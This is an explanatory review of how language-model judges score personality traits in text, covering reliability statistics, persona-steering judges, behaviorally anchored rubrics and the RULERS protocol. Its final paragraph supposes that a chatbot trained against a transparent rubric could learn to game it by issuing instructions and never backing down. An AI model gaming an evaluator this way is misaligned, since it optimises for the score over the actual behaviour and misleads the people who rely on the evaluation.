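# Rubrics, pairwise comparisons and judge panels for scoring personality traits in text with language models

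## What a trait judge measures and how it is tested

A trait judge is a language model prompted to rate how strongly a text shows a personality trait, or to choose which of two texts shows more of it. Researchers use them on interview transcripts, social-media posts and the output of other language models, mostly because human raters are slow and expensive.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his landlord has kept his deposit, and the chatbot replies, "That sounds really stressful, I'm sorry. Write to him today, give him fourteen days, and if he still hasn't paid, file a claim." Most readers would find some warmth and some assertiveness in this reply, but they would probably not all give it the same scores out of five. A judge's score is of little use until someone has checked what it corresponds to.

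The judge rates trait expression, which is how strongly a given text shows a trait, regardless of what its author is otherwise like. A chatbot may be curt in one reply and not in another. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses a judge to estimate the traits that come across in an agent's utterances, and makes no claim about the agent's "true" personality.

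Most of this research uses traits from the Big Five, which describes personality with five broad domains: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each domain contains narrower traits called facets. The judge prompt in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* lists warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness and excitement-seeking under extraversion. A single extraversion score for the deposit reply would therefore combine the two things we asked about. An everyday reader might put warmth under agreeableness, whose facets in that prompt include altruism and tender-mindedness, so a builder who asks for "warmth" has to decide which kind they mean.

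### Three targets

Researchers test a judge by comparing its scores with a reference, and studies use three kinds. Some recruit observers to read the same texts and rate them. Others use the self-report criterion, which is the writer's own questionnaire score. In a third design, the experimenter instructs a language model to write as, for example, a highly extraverted person and checks whether the judge scores the text as extraverted. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) gives the field's names for the corresponding tasks: "perception" for inferring what observers attribute to someone, "recognition" for inferring self-assessments, and "synthesis" for generating cues that should make observers attribute a chosen trait.

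Observers' ratings are the natural target for trait expression, because the observer and the judge work from the same text. People filling in a questionnaire about themselves draw on a lifetime of other evidence, and their answers often disagree with observers' ratings. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the latest 200 status updates of 1,000 Facebook users. The ratings correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at .29 on average. Ratings from Facebook friends, available for 68 of the users, did only slightly better, at .30, and correlated with GPT-4's ratings at .28. This comparison is rough, because the sample is small and the friends knew far more about the users than the status updates showed.

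Other studies also find a gap between observed and self-reported personality. In the video interviews of *AVI-Personality* (2026), agreement between observers and self-reports on generic questions was highest for extraversion, at .38. Questions chosen to draw out a particular trait raised agreement for most traits. *Comparing approaches for mitigating intergroup variability in personality recognition* (2018) describes an older study in which models predicted observed personality well but self-reported personality no better than baseline. The size of the gap varies. For symptoms of mental illness, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports agreement of .43 to .45 between self-reports and people who know the patient, and .42 for language-model ratings of diaries.

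A judge can thus report accurately what any reader would see and still fail against the self-report criterion because the writer did not show the trait. A model can also match self-reports without measuring what a reader would see. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, got weak results from prompting alone, but when they trained GPT-4.1 mini on participants' questionnaire scores, its predictions for conscientiousness reached .72 in the better of two runs. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found the worst match to self-reports where the model had no training for the task. Such training teaches a model which texts go with which questionnaire answers, but it does not show whether a reader would see conscientiousness in those transcripts.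 The argument in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* calls for caution for the same reason, since it supports its judge with evidence from self-report research while conceding that its own setting differs.

The instructed trait is a convenient target because the experimenter knows it in advance, but a model may not follow the instruction. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) instructed models to simulate high or low levels of each trait on a questionnaire. None did so consistently, although the GPT models did separate high from low extraversion. If a model instructed to be extraverted writes flat prose, an accurate judge will give it a low extraversion score and be marked wrong.

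*Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) shows that questionnaire answers can closely match an assigned personality profile and still disagree with human ratings. The study assigned profiles to language-model agents, then collected answers from the agents themselves and from other agents acting as observers. The self-reports tracked the assigned profiles more closely than the observers' reports did, at above .9 in every domain, but the observers' reports matched human ratings better. For openness, the self-reports ran in the opposite direction to the human ratings. Skill with an explicit profile also does not carry over to real authors. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), GPT-4 turned a stated profile into consistent questionnaire answers, but giving the models a real user's posts did not consistently improve their predictions of that user's answers.

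### Reliability, agreement and the statistics for each

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that would recur if the researcher repeated the measurement. Agreement with humans is how closely the judge's scores match human observers' ratings of the same texts. A program that scored warmth by counting exclamation marks would be perfectly reliable but a poor judge of warmth.

Language models can give highly repeatable trait scores that correlate only weakly with self-reports. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, had GPT-4.1 mini rate 50 interviews three times, shuffling the order of the segments. The repeated scores agreed at .81 or better in every domain, and perfectly for conscientiousness. Across 518 interviews, however, the highest correlation with self-reported conscientiousness among four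 models prompted only for scores was .25. Some of that shortfall reflects the difference between how people rate themselves and how observers rate them.

Studies report these results in three main statistics, which can differ widely on the same data. For example, human raters might score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 for warmth on a five-point scale, while a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

- Pearson's r measures how well a straight line maps one set of scores onto the other. It is 1.00 here, because the judge has the order and the spacing right. A constant error of one point makes no difference to r.
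- The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from differences between the texts. In its absolute-agreement form the constant error counts against the judge, and the value falls to .77. Another form, for consistency, disregards constant errors, so it matters which one a study used.
- Cohen's kappa treats scores as categories and corrects for luck. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what two raters would reach by handing out their usual mix of scores at random. The judge never gives the same number as the humans, so kappa is −.23. Its basic form gives no credit for near misses or for the right order.

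Whether a judge needs to get the level of scores right or only their ranking depends on the use. A judge that scores warmth a point too high throughout can still rank chatbots, but it is unsuitable for flagging every reply below 2. Peters and Matz found that on several traits GPT's scores were further from the questionnaire scores for men than for women, although the correlations within each gender did not differ significantly. A builder also cannot rely on one standard correction for level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored the Facebook users too low on conscientiousness and agreeableness, while the models in the 2025 interview study scored their speakers too high on both.

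Correcting for chance agreement matters most when there are few categories. In the same interview study, Zhu and colleagues sorted scores into low, moderate and high and counted how often a model's score fell within one category of the self-report. For most traits this happened more than 70% of the time, and Meta's Llama model, when it reasoned before scoring, reached 100% on three traits. But kappa, which corrects for chance, never rose above .11. With three categories, a judge that always answers "moderate" is never off by more than one, and Llama's scores did cluster in the middle.

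All of these statistics also make a judge look better than it is if the tester picks easy texts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) checked its judge against people on pairs where the judge scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Success on such pairs rules out gross errors but is not evidence that the judge can tell a 45 from a 55. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) calls judges' numerical scores unreliable at fine resolution and uses its judge only as a coarse three-way filter. Even then, precision (the share of the judge's picks that human labels confirmed) was .79, and recall (the share of the humans' picks that the judge found) was .82.

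### Averaging, and the ceiling on agreement

Averaging several ratings of a text cancels some of the random error in each. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the gain. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If a single rating has a reliability of .40, the average of four has a reliability of 1.6 / 2.2, or .73. Eight ratings give .84, and reaching .90 takes fourteen, so the first few added ratings help most. The formula assumes that the ratings are equally good and that their errors are independent. Three runs of one model with one prompt share any error in how the model interprets "warm", and averaging does not remove it, so a later section separates the sources of error.

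Random error also limits how strongly two sets of scores can correlate, an effect called attenuation. The highest correlation a study can expect is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For a judge at .80 and a human criterion at .50, that is √(.80 × .50), or about .63, even if the judge and the humans are responding to exactly the same thing. Dividing an observed correlation of .50 by this maximum gives a corrected correlation of about .79. Researchers often report the corrected figure, but it is only as trustworthy as the reliability estimates used to compute it.

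A team with a disappointing correlation may do better to collect more human ratings than to rewrite the prompt. Raising the judge's reliability from .80 to .95 lifts the ceiling on the correlation only from .63 to .69. Quadrupling the number of human raters raises the criterion's reliability from .50 to .80, by the Spearman-Brown formula, and lifts the ceiling from .63 to .80.

People can disagree severely when they rate a single text. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports intraclass correlations of .18 to .43 for people's ratings of individual chatbot replies. Even a flawless judge could correlate with ratings that noisy at only about .42 to .66, so a study would need more reliable human ratings to show that a judge is better than that.

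Authors often claim that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, report this for a GPT-5 judge that scored the quality of people's work rather than traits. The comparison is a sensible check, but two people agree much less than a judge and a person could. If one human rating has reliability .40, two people's ratings will correlate at about .40, while a flawless judge's would correlate at .63 with one person's ratings and .85 with the average of four people's.

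High agreement among human raters does not guarantee that their ratings are a good criterion. In one study, participants used a chatbot after reading a description that overstated, understated or matched its abilities. Those who had read the flattering description still rated the chatbot more favorably after three tasks, although the description had no effect on the quality of their work. They were rating usefulness and intelligence, but prior information could plausibly bias trait ratings too. If every rater knows which company's model wrote a reply, a shared prejudice will make the ratings more consistent and raise the apparent ceiling on a judge's agreement with them, so raters should see only the text.

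### Single texts and averages

Agreement between human and judge ratings usually improves when researchers first average the ratings over many texts by the same author. Contreras found correlations of .14 to .60 for single replies and .38 to .78 for averages per model. Averaging over texts, like averaging over raters, partly cancels the oddities of particular replies and of the people who happened to rate them. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) reports correlations of .76 to .87 between ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures and the pooled ratings of 600 people. Because the human ratings were heavily averaged and the people rated were well known, we can infer little from this result about how well a judge would rate a single reply.

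Averaging scores by model can also hide a bad judge. If one chatbot writes long, warm replies and another writes short, cold ones, a judge that responds only to length will rank the two correctly for warmth but be useless for finding the coldest reply from either. A correlation based on each model's average scores therefore supports claims about models, but screening individual replies requires agreement figures for individual replies.

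Researchers have four main views on how to build a judge that does well on these tests. Some think a bare-name prompt, which names the trait and adds at most a one-line definition, is enough to get a usable absolute score for each text, because a capable model has already learned what people mean by "warm". Advocates of anchored rubrics want observable behavior described for every point on the scale, so that a 4 means the same thing each time. Others distrust scores of any kind and prefer pairwise comparisons, which a Bradley-Terry model converts into positions on a single scale. A fourth group thinks any single judge and prompt will have quirks, and that the money is better spent on averaging over a panel of models and repeated runs.

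## The case for a short prompt and a single score

The simplest trait judge uses a bare-name prompt, which names the trait without defining it. The builder asks the model to "Rate how warm this reply is from 0 to 100" and records the number. Defenders of this approach see little to gain from a longer prompt. They argue that a capable model has learned the everyday sense of "warm", which untrained observers also use in their ratings, so the judge already measures the right thing.

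A longer prompt also brings in its author's theory of the trait. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to control a model's personality, describes low agreeableness as competitive, skeptical and direct, with a preference for straightforward communication. The chatbot that told the tenant to write to his landlord today was direct, but few readers would call it disagreeable. A judge that applied this description literally would give the reply a lower agreeableness score. A prompt that lists more behaviors makes the judge rely on more debatable choices like this one.

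Defenders add that many research questions concern large differences. Someone who wants to know whether a model has turned from polite to abusive does not need a scale that separates a 62 from a 66. Short answers also save considerable computation when there are hundreds of thousands of texts to judge. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that asking for the score before the explanation cut each judgment from about 150 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) to 10, and that the scores agreed better with human annotations.

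### The judge used in steering research

Much of the recent work with short trait prompts comes from persona steering. Researchers have a model write some replies that show a trait and others that avoid it, then subtract the model's average internal activity for the second set from its average for the first. The difference is called a persona vector. Adding it to the model's internal activity while it writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it. To measure how much the trait changes, researchers must score many replies.

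Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe a typical judge, which they adapted from the 2025 work by Chen and colleagues that introduced persona vectors. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini, and a rating goes as follows:

1. The prompt names the trait and describes it in a few sentences. For humor, it mentions playful, light-hearted or witty language and lists jokes, puns and wordplay as examples.
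2. The user's question and the model's reply follow, with an instruction to consider only this trait.
3. The judge must answer with a number from 0 (trait not present at all) to 100 (trait strongly present) and nothing else. If the model clearly refused to answer the question, the judge writes "REFUSAL" instead.
4. Software looks up the 20 likeliest tokens for the judge's answer, keeps those that are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and averages them, giving likelier numbers more weight.

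The description makes this prompt somewhat longer than a bare-name prompt, but it is not an anchored rubric because it describes no behavior for any point on the scale. The model has to infer what a 50 looks like. Izawa and colleagues' separate coherence prompt does define a 50, as an answer that makes some sense but seems confused.

The last step produces the expected score:

expected score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s),

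where s stands for each number the software kept and p(s) for the probability the judge gives it. The division corrects for any probability that went to other answers, such as "REFUSAL". If the judge puts .2 on 60, .5 on 70 and .3 on 80, the expected score is 12 + 35 + 24, or 71.

A score sampled at random from these probabilities would be 60, 70 or 80, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Averaging three samples would reduce that to about 4. The expected score removes this noise with a single call. It also separates two replies whose most likely score is 70 if the judge leans toward 80 for one and toward 60 for the other.

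Like an average over repeated runs, the expected score doesn't correct errors in how the judge interprets the trait. A score of 70 can also come from an even split between 40 and 100, so the score alone doesn't show how widely the judge's probabilities were spread. The method relies on the judge giving its number immediately, and a later section covers how reasoning first affects the probabilities.

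Some evidence favors the 0–100 scale itself, although it doesn't come from trait ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares judges of sentiment and toxicity with human raters, converting all scores to a seven-point scale. Of the judge designs that used a 0–100 scale, 33% were off by more than half a point on average, compared with 50% of those that used 1–7 and 55% of those that used −3 to 3. A later section covers tests of short prompts against fuller ones.

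### An early bare-name prompt

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, used a minimal prompt. They had 566 Americans send 15 messages each to a GPT-4 chatbot and then fill in a Big Five questionnaire. They then gave GPT-4 the transcripts and told it to rate each user from 1 to 5 on the five domains, which they named but did not define. They suggested that it pay attention to how personality might show in the user's responses, and told it to "Provide only the numbers." They averaged three rounds of scoring.

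The scoring prompt was the same throughout, but the chatbot's own instructions differed between groups of participants. Some participants talked to a chatbot with secret instructions to assess their personality, others to one that tried to get to know them, and the rest to an ordinary "helpful assistant". The correlations with the self-report criterion differed a great deal:

| Chatbot's instructions | Mean correlation | Range across traits and user groups |
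|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's personality | .44 | .25 to .64 |
| Get to know the user | .22 | .07 to .37 |
| Be a helpful assistant | .12 | .00 to .21 |

The same judge with the same prompt did almost four times as well when the chatbot had encouraged people to talk about themselves. The defenders have a fair point, then, because the limit here seems to lie largely in the text. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe reveals little about how conscientious he is, so any rubric would have little evidence to work with.

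However, Peters and colleagues did not try a longer prompt, so we can't tell from their results how much the short one missed. They call their results a lower bound and expect more sophisticated prompting or further training to improve them. GPT-4's scores were also lower than the questionnaire scores on every trait, by roughly a point out of five for conscientiousness and by more for extraversion and neuroticism. People may not show much extraversion to a chatbot, but the prompt also gave GPT-4 no indication of what a 3 should mean, so we should not expect it to get the level right.

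### Checks on far-apart pairs

Steering researchers usually validate their judges against people who read the same texts. Izawa and colleagues showed three annotators 60 pairs of replies, ten for each of six personas, and asked which reply in each pair showed more of the trait. The annotators chose the reply with the higher judge score in 92.8% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement ranged from 86.7% for the "evil" persona to 100% for "passionate".

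*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports a similar check with two raters and four traits. One rater assessed 120 pairs and the other 190, and each agreed with the judge 91% of the time. Agreement was lowest for humor, at 87% and 86%.

These figures are high, but the researchers chose pairs whose scores were far apart. Izawa and colleagues matched replies that the judge had scored above 80 with replies it had scored between 10 and 30. The pairs in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, described earlier, were also more than 50 points apart. A very noisy judge could pass such a test. Suppose two replies really differ by 60 points and the judge's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 30 points. The judge will still put them in the right order 92% of the time. If they differ by 10 points, it will be right only 59% of the time.

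The actual judges are probably better than this imaginary one, since some of the disagreements must be the annotators' mistakes. Agreement of 92% on such pairs rules out gross errors, but both a good judge and a poor one could reach it.

A middling score may not mean that the trait is moderately present. Izawa and colleagues print a series of steered replies to a question about recycling, with their scores. As they increased the steering toward humor, the text became gibberish that kept repeating the word "like". One of these replies scored 2.2 for coherence but 68.8 for humor, and a mildly amusing reply might get the same humor score. The validation could not reveal this problem because the researchers used only replies with coherence scores of 80 or more for the trait comparisons. This sensibly kept annotators from choosing the better-written reply, but it means that the 92.8% applies only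 to coherent text.

Researchers use the middle of the scale as a cutoff. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* builds its vectors only from replies that score above 50 for both the trait and coherence, so small scoring errors around 50 affect which replies are used.

### The reply that large shifts are what matters

Defenders of a short prompt and a single score can argue that steering research is mostly about large shifts, and they are often right. Feng and colleagues raised the average carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8 by adding a persona vector, and raised nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8 at double strength. Noise in the judge could not plausibly produce changes that large.

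In some experiments, hardly any replies score in the middle of the scale, either. When *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* repeated part of its work with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, one set of steered replies had a mean "evil" score of 47.8 and a standard deviation of 48.8. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean on a 0–100 scale is about 50, so nearly all the replies must have scored close to 0 or 100. For data like these, a test on extreme pairs covers most of what the judge has to do. Humor is different because steering early in training often made the model only mildly playful. One attempt at a joke about a refrigerator, for example, scored 39.6.

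Defenders can also argue that averaging reduces the effect of a judge's errors. Even the imaginary judge with an error of 30 points could detect a 10-point difference between two sets of 200 replies, because the standard error of the difference would be 3 points. This works if the errors are random, but they may not be. Izawa and colleagues noticed that steered replies with low coherence often contained whole words in capitals, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. A judge that gave higher passion scores to replies with capitals would exaggerate the effect of steering, however many replies it scored.

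Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, rely on a 10-point difference in scores, which is much smaller than the gaps on which the other studies validated their judges. They tested 53 traits in two models and called a trait "natural" if its average score was at least 70 without steering and steering raised it by no more than 10 points. Traits that started lower and gained at least 10 points were "steerable", and most of the rest were "intractable". They also used a different judge, gpt-oss-20b, and compared it with GPT-4.1 mini on three traits. The two judges' scores followed similar curves as steering increased, but no human rated how strongly the replies showed the traits.

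Zeng and colleagues say that readers should treat the labels as a "coarse three-way partition", and they checked what happened to the labels when they moved each cutoff by five points. A psychologist who had not seen the results also marked which of 17 traits were desirable in a clinician, and those answers matched the models' default behavior on 16. I would find this more persuasive if desirability and trait expression were easier to tell apart, because a judge that gave any competent reply high marks for every good-sounding trait would produce much the same match.

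Feng and colleagues ran a more informative check. They sampled 200 replies across four steering strengths, including zero, rather than only the extremes. Three experts rated each reply, and GPT-4.1 mini's ratings correlated with the experts' average at .91 across the ten trait poles and at least .88 for each pole. But each pole had only 20 replies, and the range of steering strengths still made the replies vary widely, which raises correlations. More importantly for the short prompt, the experts and the judge used a rubric with a five-point scale. The paper's main steering scores come from a different prompt with a 0–100 scale, so the .91 does not directly validate them.

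Feng and colleagues compared 0–100 scores from three judge models made by different companies. The judges' averages were very close even in the middle of the scale, at 45.4, 44.9 and 46.1 for how outgoing unsteered replies were. This is good evidence that the averages repeat across judges, but models trained on similar text could misread a trait in the same way. A builder who wants to compare two fairly warm chatbots should therefore first have people rate replies from that part of the scale.

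## The case for rubrics anchored in behavior

An anchored rubric describes the behavior to look for at each score, so the judge doesn't have to decide what separates a 2 from a 4. Advocates expect this to make scores more repeatable, and they also like being able to check a score against the reply. For example, a score of 4 is wrong if the rubric requires a plain recommendation for a 4 and the reply contains none.

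Industrial psychologists tried this remedy on human raters decades ago, and the benefits they found were smaller than its advocates expected.

### How psychologists build an anchored scale

Early appraisal forms had supervisors rate each quality, such as leadership, on a line marked only with numbers or adjectives. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) reports that decades of studies found ratings on such scales unreliable, too generous and bunched together. Many scholars blamed these problems on the scales' lack of guidance.

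The raw material for better guidance came from Flanagan's critical incident technique (1954). Flanagan asked qualified observers to report exceptionally good or poor behavior in the critical parts of a job. A report usually described the situation and what the person did, and sometimes how it turned out. For military officers alone, he and his colleagues collected more than 3,000 incidents. In 1963 Smith and Kendall published a way to turn incidents into behaviorally anchored rating scales. In outline, it works like this:

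1. People who know the job write down incidents of good, poor and middling performance.
2. The builders sort the incidents by the trait each one shows, and define the traits.
3. A second group receives the definitions and the unsorted incidents, and assigns each incident to a trait.
4. The builders drop incidents that move. Suppose the first group filed "corrects the customer's arithmetic" under assertiveness, but half of the second group put it under conscientiousness. That incident goes.
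5. Raters score how much of the trait each remaining incident shows, and the builders drop any incident whose scores vary widely.
6. The builders place the rest on the scale at their average scores, where they serve as anchors. Finished scales usually have five to nine points.

Smith and Kendall called the re-sorting "retranslation" because it resembles translating a passage into another language and back to see whether the meaning survives. Re-sorting removes behaviors that people can't tie to a single trait, while the scoring in step 5 removes those whose level is disputed. Neither step can add a behavior that nobody reported.

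### What the research on human raters found

The early comparisons mildly favored behaviorally anchored scales. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975), 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates on scales with behavioral anchors, scales with the same dimensions and definitions but no anchors, and scales that listed traits. The anchored scales did "somewhat" better than the other two on three of four measures. The National Research Council also describes a 1973 study of 537 department-store managers, in which anchored scales produced less leniency and less halo (similar ratings for a person on every dimension) than a method that rated each behavior separately. The raters had helped develop the scales, which may have made them unusually careful users.

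Atkin and Conlon (1978), in *Behaviorally anchored rating scales*, argued that behaviorally anchored scales, and appraisal methods in general, had unsolved theoretical problems. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles and found that researchers defined and calculated "rating errors" inconsistently. Which of two scales looked better could therefore depend on the definition used. Low halo is also a doubtful sign of accuracy, since some people really are good at several things.

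Landy and Farr argued in 1980 that the search for rating errors had reached diminishing returns. In 1991, the National Research Council reported a consensus among several reviews that the format of a scale has very little effect, as long as the dimensions and anchors are clear. It found no compelling evidence that behavioral scales are better than other scales made with the same care.

In some of the comparisons, researchers had used Smith and Kendall's procedure to produce the dimensions for both scales, so they were testing two ways of presenting the same dimensions. Even the plain scale drew on the collected incidents and definitions, which a judge prompt that only names the trait lacks. The human research therefore supports defining a trait carefully more strongly than it supports printing a behavior beside each number.

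Supervisors also rate months of work from memory. The Council cites evidence that they remember general impressions of an employee and may reconstruct the behavior from those impressions when they fill out a rating form. Anchors can't help much if the rater has forgotten what happened. A language-model judge has the whole reply in its prompt, so anchors may help it more, although it could still form a general impression and score everything to match.

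Job interviews are a closer comparison, because interviewers rate answers they have just heard. Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) say in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* that anchored scales in structured interviews are associated with higher reliability, better prediction and less bias. But in structured interviews, interviewers also ask every candidate the same questions, so we can't tell from this association how much the anchors contribute.

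Kell and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the time and effort needed to build the scales. They collected incidents online from 68 people for 12 interview questions about social skills, and found the incidents good enough to build scales from. Collecting examples for a trait judge is even easier, because chatbot replies are plentiful. People still need to do the re-sorting, because if a model did it, the results would only reflect that model's interpretation of the trait.

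### Writing anchors for a language model

For a trait judge, the incidents are behaviors in the replies, such as contradicting the user or offering a choice of plans. Every anchor must describe something visible in the text, such as "recommends something without hedging" rather than "is confident." Smith and Kendall's anchors often described what a rater could *expect* an employee to do. That suits a supervisor who has watched someone for a year, but it would encourage a judge to guess what the author is like on other occasions.

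Each anchor should also contain only one behavior. *What Is a BARS (Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale)?*, a guide from the vendor Fabric, includes an example in which a customer-support agent earns a "4" by acknowledging the problem, restating it, walking the customer through the solution and confirming that it worked. This is clearer than "good communication", but an agent who did only three of the four things has no obvious score.

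The rubric needs to describe both poles of a trait, because the opposite of a trait differs from its absence. The scales in the steering studies run only from absent to strongly present. On a warmth scale of that kind, an insult and a reply that correctly states an exchange rate could both score 0.

The judge needs a "no evidence" option. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and the chatbot answers "Lima", a judge forced to rate assertiveness may settle on 3, the same score it would give a moderately assertive reply. The builder should leave "no evidence" replies out of the average but report how many there were. Without that count, readers couldn't tell that the average for a chatbot that rarely commits itself comes from only the few replies in which it did.

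Asking the judge to quote the words that support each score makes the score easier to check, and software can confirm that those words occur in the reply. Computing the expected score described in the previous section requires the judge to give the number first, so a builder who wants both has to ask for the quotation afterward. The judge may then choose a quotation to fit the score it has already given.

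A reverse-worded rubric guards against a judge's preference for high or low numbers. For assertiveness, the second rubric would rate deference, with 5 as the most deferential, and the builder would subtract the result from 6. Suppose a reply deserves a 4 for assertiveness, and therefore a 2 for deference, but the judge always scores half a point too high, giving 4.5 and 2.5. The reversed score becomes 3.5, and averaging it with the 4.5 gives the correct 4. The gap between the two scores also reveals the bias, which repeated runs of the first rubric would not.

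### An example: assertiveness in chatbot replies

The scale below has five points. The National Research Council reports that using more than five does not make human ratings more reliable. This may not hold for language models, and the 0–100 scale did better in the sentiment and toxicity tests described earlier. The judge sees the conversation so far but scores only the latest reply.

| Score | Anchor |
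|---|---|
| 1 | Drops an earlier recommendation because the user dislikes it |
| 2 | Lists options without preferring any |
| 3 | Recommends something in tentative words, such as "you might consider" |
| 4 | Recommends something in plain words, such as "write to him today" |
| 5 | Keeps to a recommendation that the user has rejected |
| No evidence | The user has not asked for advice or proposed a plan |

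If two anchors fit, the judge uses the one further from 3. I made up this scale to show the format, and a real one would need the re-sorting and scoring described above.

Suppose the tenant with the missing deposit rejects the chatbot's suggestion to write to his landlord and says he would rather post the landlord's home address online. The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry, this must be exhausting, and I can see the temptation. But please don't post his address. It won't get your deposit back, and the letter might. Send it tonight."

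A judge asked only to rate the reply's assertiveness from 1 to 5 has to weigh the apology, the sympathy and the "please" against two firm instructions. It might put a probability of .1 on 2, .5 on 3 and .4 on 4, for an expected score of 3.3. With the anchors, the same judge would look for a recommendation, find "Send it tonight", and note that the user had already rejected the letter. The reply fits both 4 and 5, so under the rule the judge should choose 5. It might now put .8 on 5 and .2 on 4, for an expected score of 4.8. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate the intended effect of the anchors. No anchor refers to sympathy, so the gentle opening should no longer lower the score.

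Whether 4.8 is the better score depends on what the researcher wants to know. If she is studying whether chatbots give way under pressure, 4.8 is better because the chatbot stood firm. But ordinary readers might find the reply rather gentle and give it a 3. A judge meant to predict their impressions would do better with a short prompt that only names the trait.

A reply can score 1 or 5 on this scale only if the user has objected to something. If users argue with one chatbot and not another, the two chatbots' average scores aren't comparable, so the builder should give both the same conversations to continue.

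A builder could also put the tenant's conversation into the prompt as a reference example and tell the judge that the last reply deserves a 5. An anchor describes only one behavior, but a reference example also has a topic, a length and a tone, and the judge may match new replies to it on any of these. After seeing this one, the judge might give higher scores to replies that begin with an apology. But the example also shows that a reply can be sympathetic and still earn a 5, which the anchor doesn't state. Using several examples for each score, with different topics and tones, should make the judge less likely to reward incidental features of any one example. The examples should come from outside the set of replies used to test the judge. A later section covers whether reference examples help.

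### The RULERS protocol

A judge may still apply a good rubric differently from one text to the next. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol, RULERS, to prevent this. They developed it for student essays, summaries and sentences generated from data, so using it for personality traits would be an extension.

First, a language model turns the human rubric into a package containing the traits to score, descriptions of the score levels, a checklist (20 items in the experiments) and rules about what counts as evidence. The model might produce a different package on another day, so the researchers generate it once and lock it. They store it with a hash, a short code, computed from the file, that changes if anyone edits the contents. The judge then uses the same package for every text.

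Next, software divides the text into numbered sentences and paragraphs, and the judge marks each checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. The judge quotes a sentence as evidence of a claim or a spelling mistake, and a passage from a paragraph as evidence of how an argument develops. For tone, it writes a short diagnosis and supports it with quotations. When an item can't be tied to particular words, the judge lowers its stated confidence or flags the text for human review. Much of what readers mean by warmth would probably fall under these last two kinds of item.

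Software then checks that each quotation appears where the judge said it did. The judge must also briefly explain why each trait score is not one level higher or lower, and it may not give every trait the same score unless these explanations justify it. To get a trait's score, the software adds the marks for its items and divides by the highest possible total. Five items marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 give 7 out of 10, or .7. On a five-point scale, that is 1 + .7 × 4, or 3.8, which rounds to 4.

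The last stage adjusts the results to the way people use the scale. Hong and colleagues fitted a regression on 200 human-scored texts to predict the human score from the trait scores and a few other signals. They then matched the distribution of predicted scores to the distribution of human scores, so that a text whose predicted score falls at the 30th percentile of the calibration texts receives the human score at the 30th percentile. They applied the fitted adjustment unchanged to new texts.

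In one example, the judge scored an essay urging people to join a program called the Seagoing Cowboys. It gave the essay 4 for position, 4 for evidence, 3 for organization and 3 for language, an average of 3.5 on a six-point scale. Calibration raised this to 4, matching the human score. All eight pieces of evidence the judge cited passed the check, but one is weak. To show how well the essay orders its reasons, the judge cited a sentence saying that people should join "for a few different reasons". That sentence reveals almost nothing about the order of the reasons, but it passed because the check tests only whether a quotation appears in the essay.

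The regression also used the essay's length. Longer essays may well be better, but length would be a risky input for a trait judge. If the warm replies in the calibration set happened to be long, the regression could learn to raise the warmth score of any long reply. A builder adapting RULERS should leave length out, or at least check how the scores change without it.

RULERS agreed with human scores better than four other methods did in most of Hong and colleagues' tests, which a later section examines. But locking a rubric doesn't improve its contents, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague or incomplete rubric may remain so once locked.

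### Can anchors reduce a trait to a checklist?

Critics of anchored rubrics worry that a judge will look only for the listed behaviors. The National Research Council cites some evidence that human raters do this and overlook other behavior that may matter. It also warns that a detailed list of a manager's tasks may draw attention to trivial ones.

The assertiveness scale above has this fault. Suppose the tenant tells the chatbot to write a threatening letter and it answers, "No, I won't write that." Most readers would call this assertive, but a literal judge could record "no evidence" because the tenant hasn't asked for advice or proposed a plan. The problem gets worse if developers train a chatbot to score well on the scale, because it could learn to issue instructions and never back down. Hong and colleagues warn that a transparent, standardized evaluator may be easier to game.

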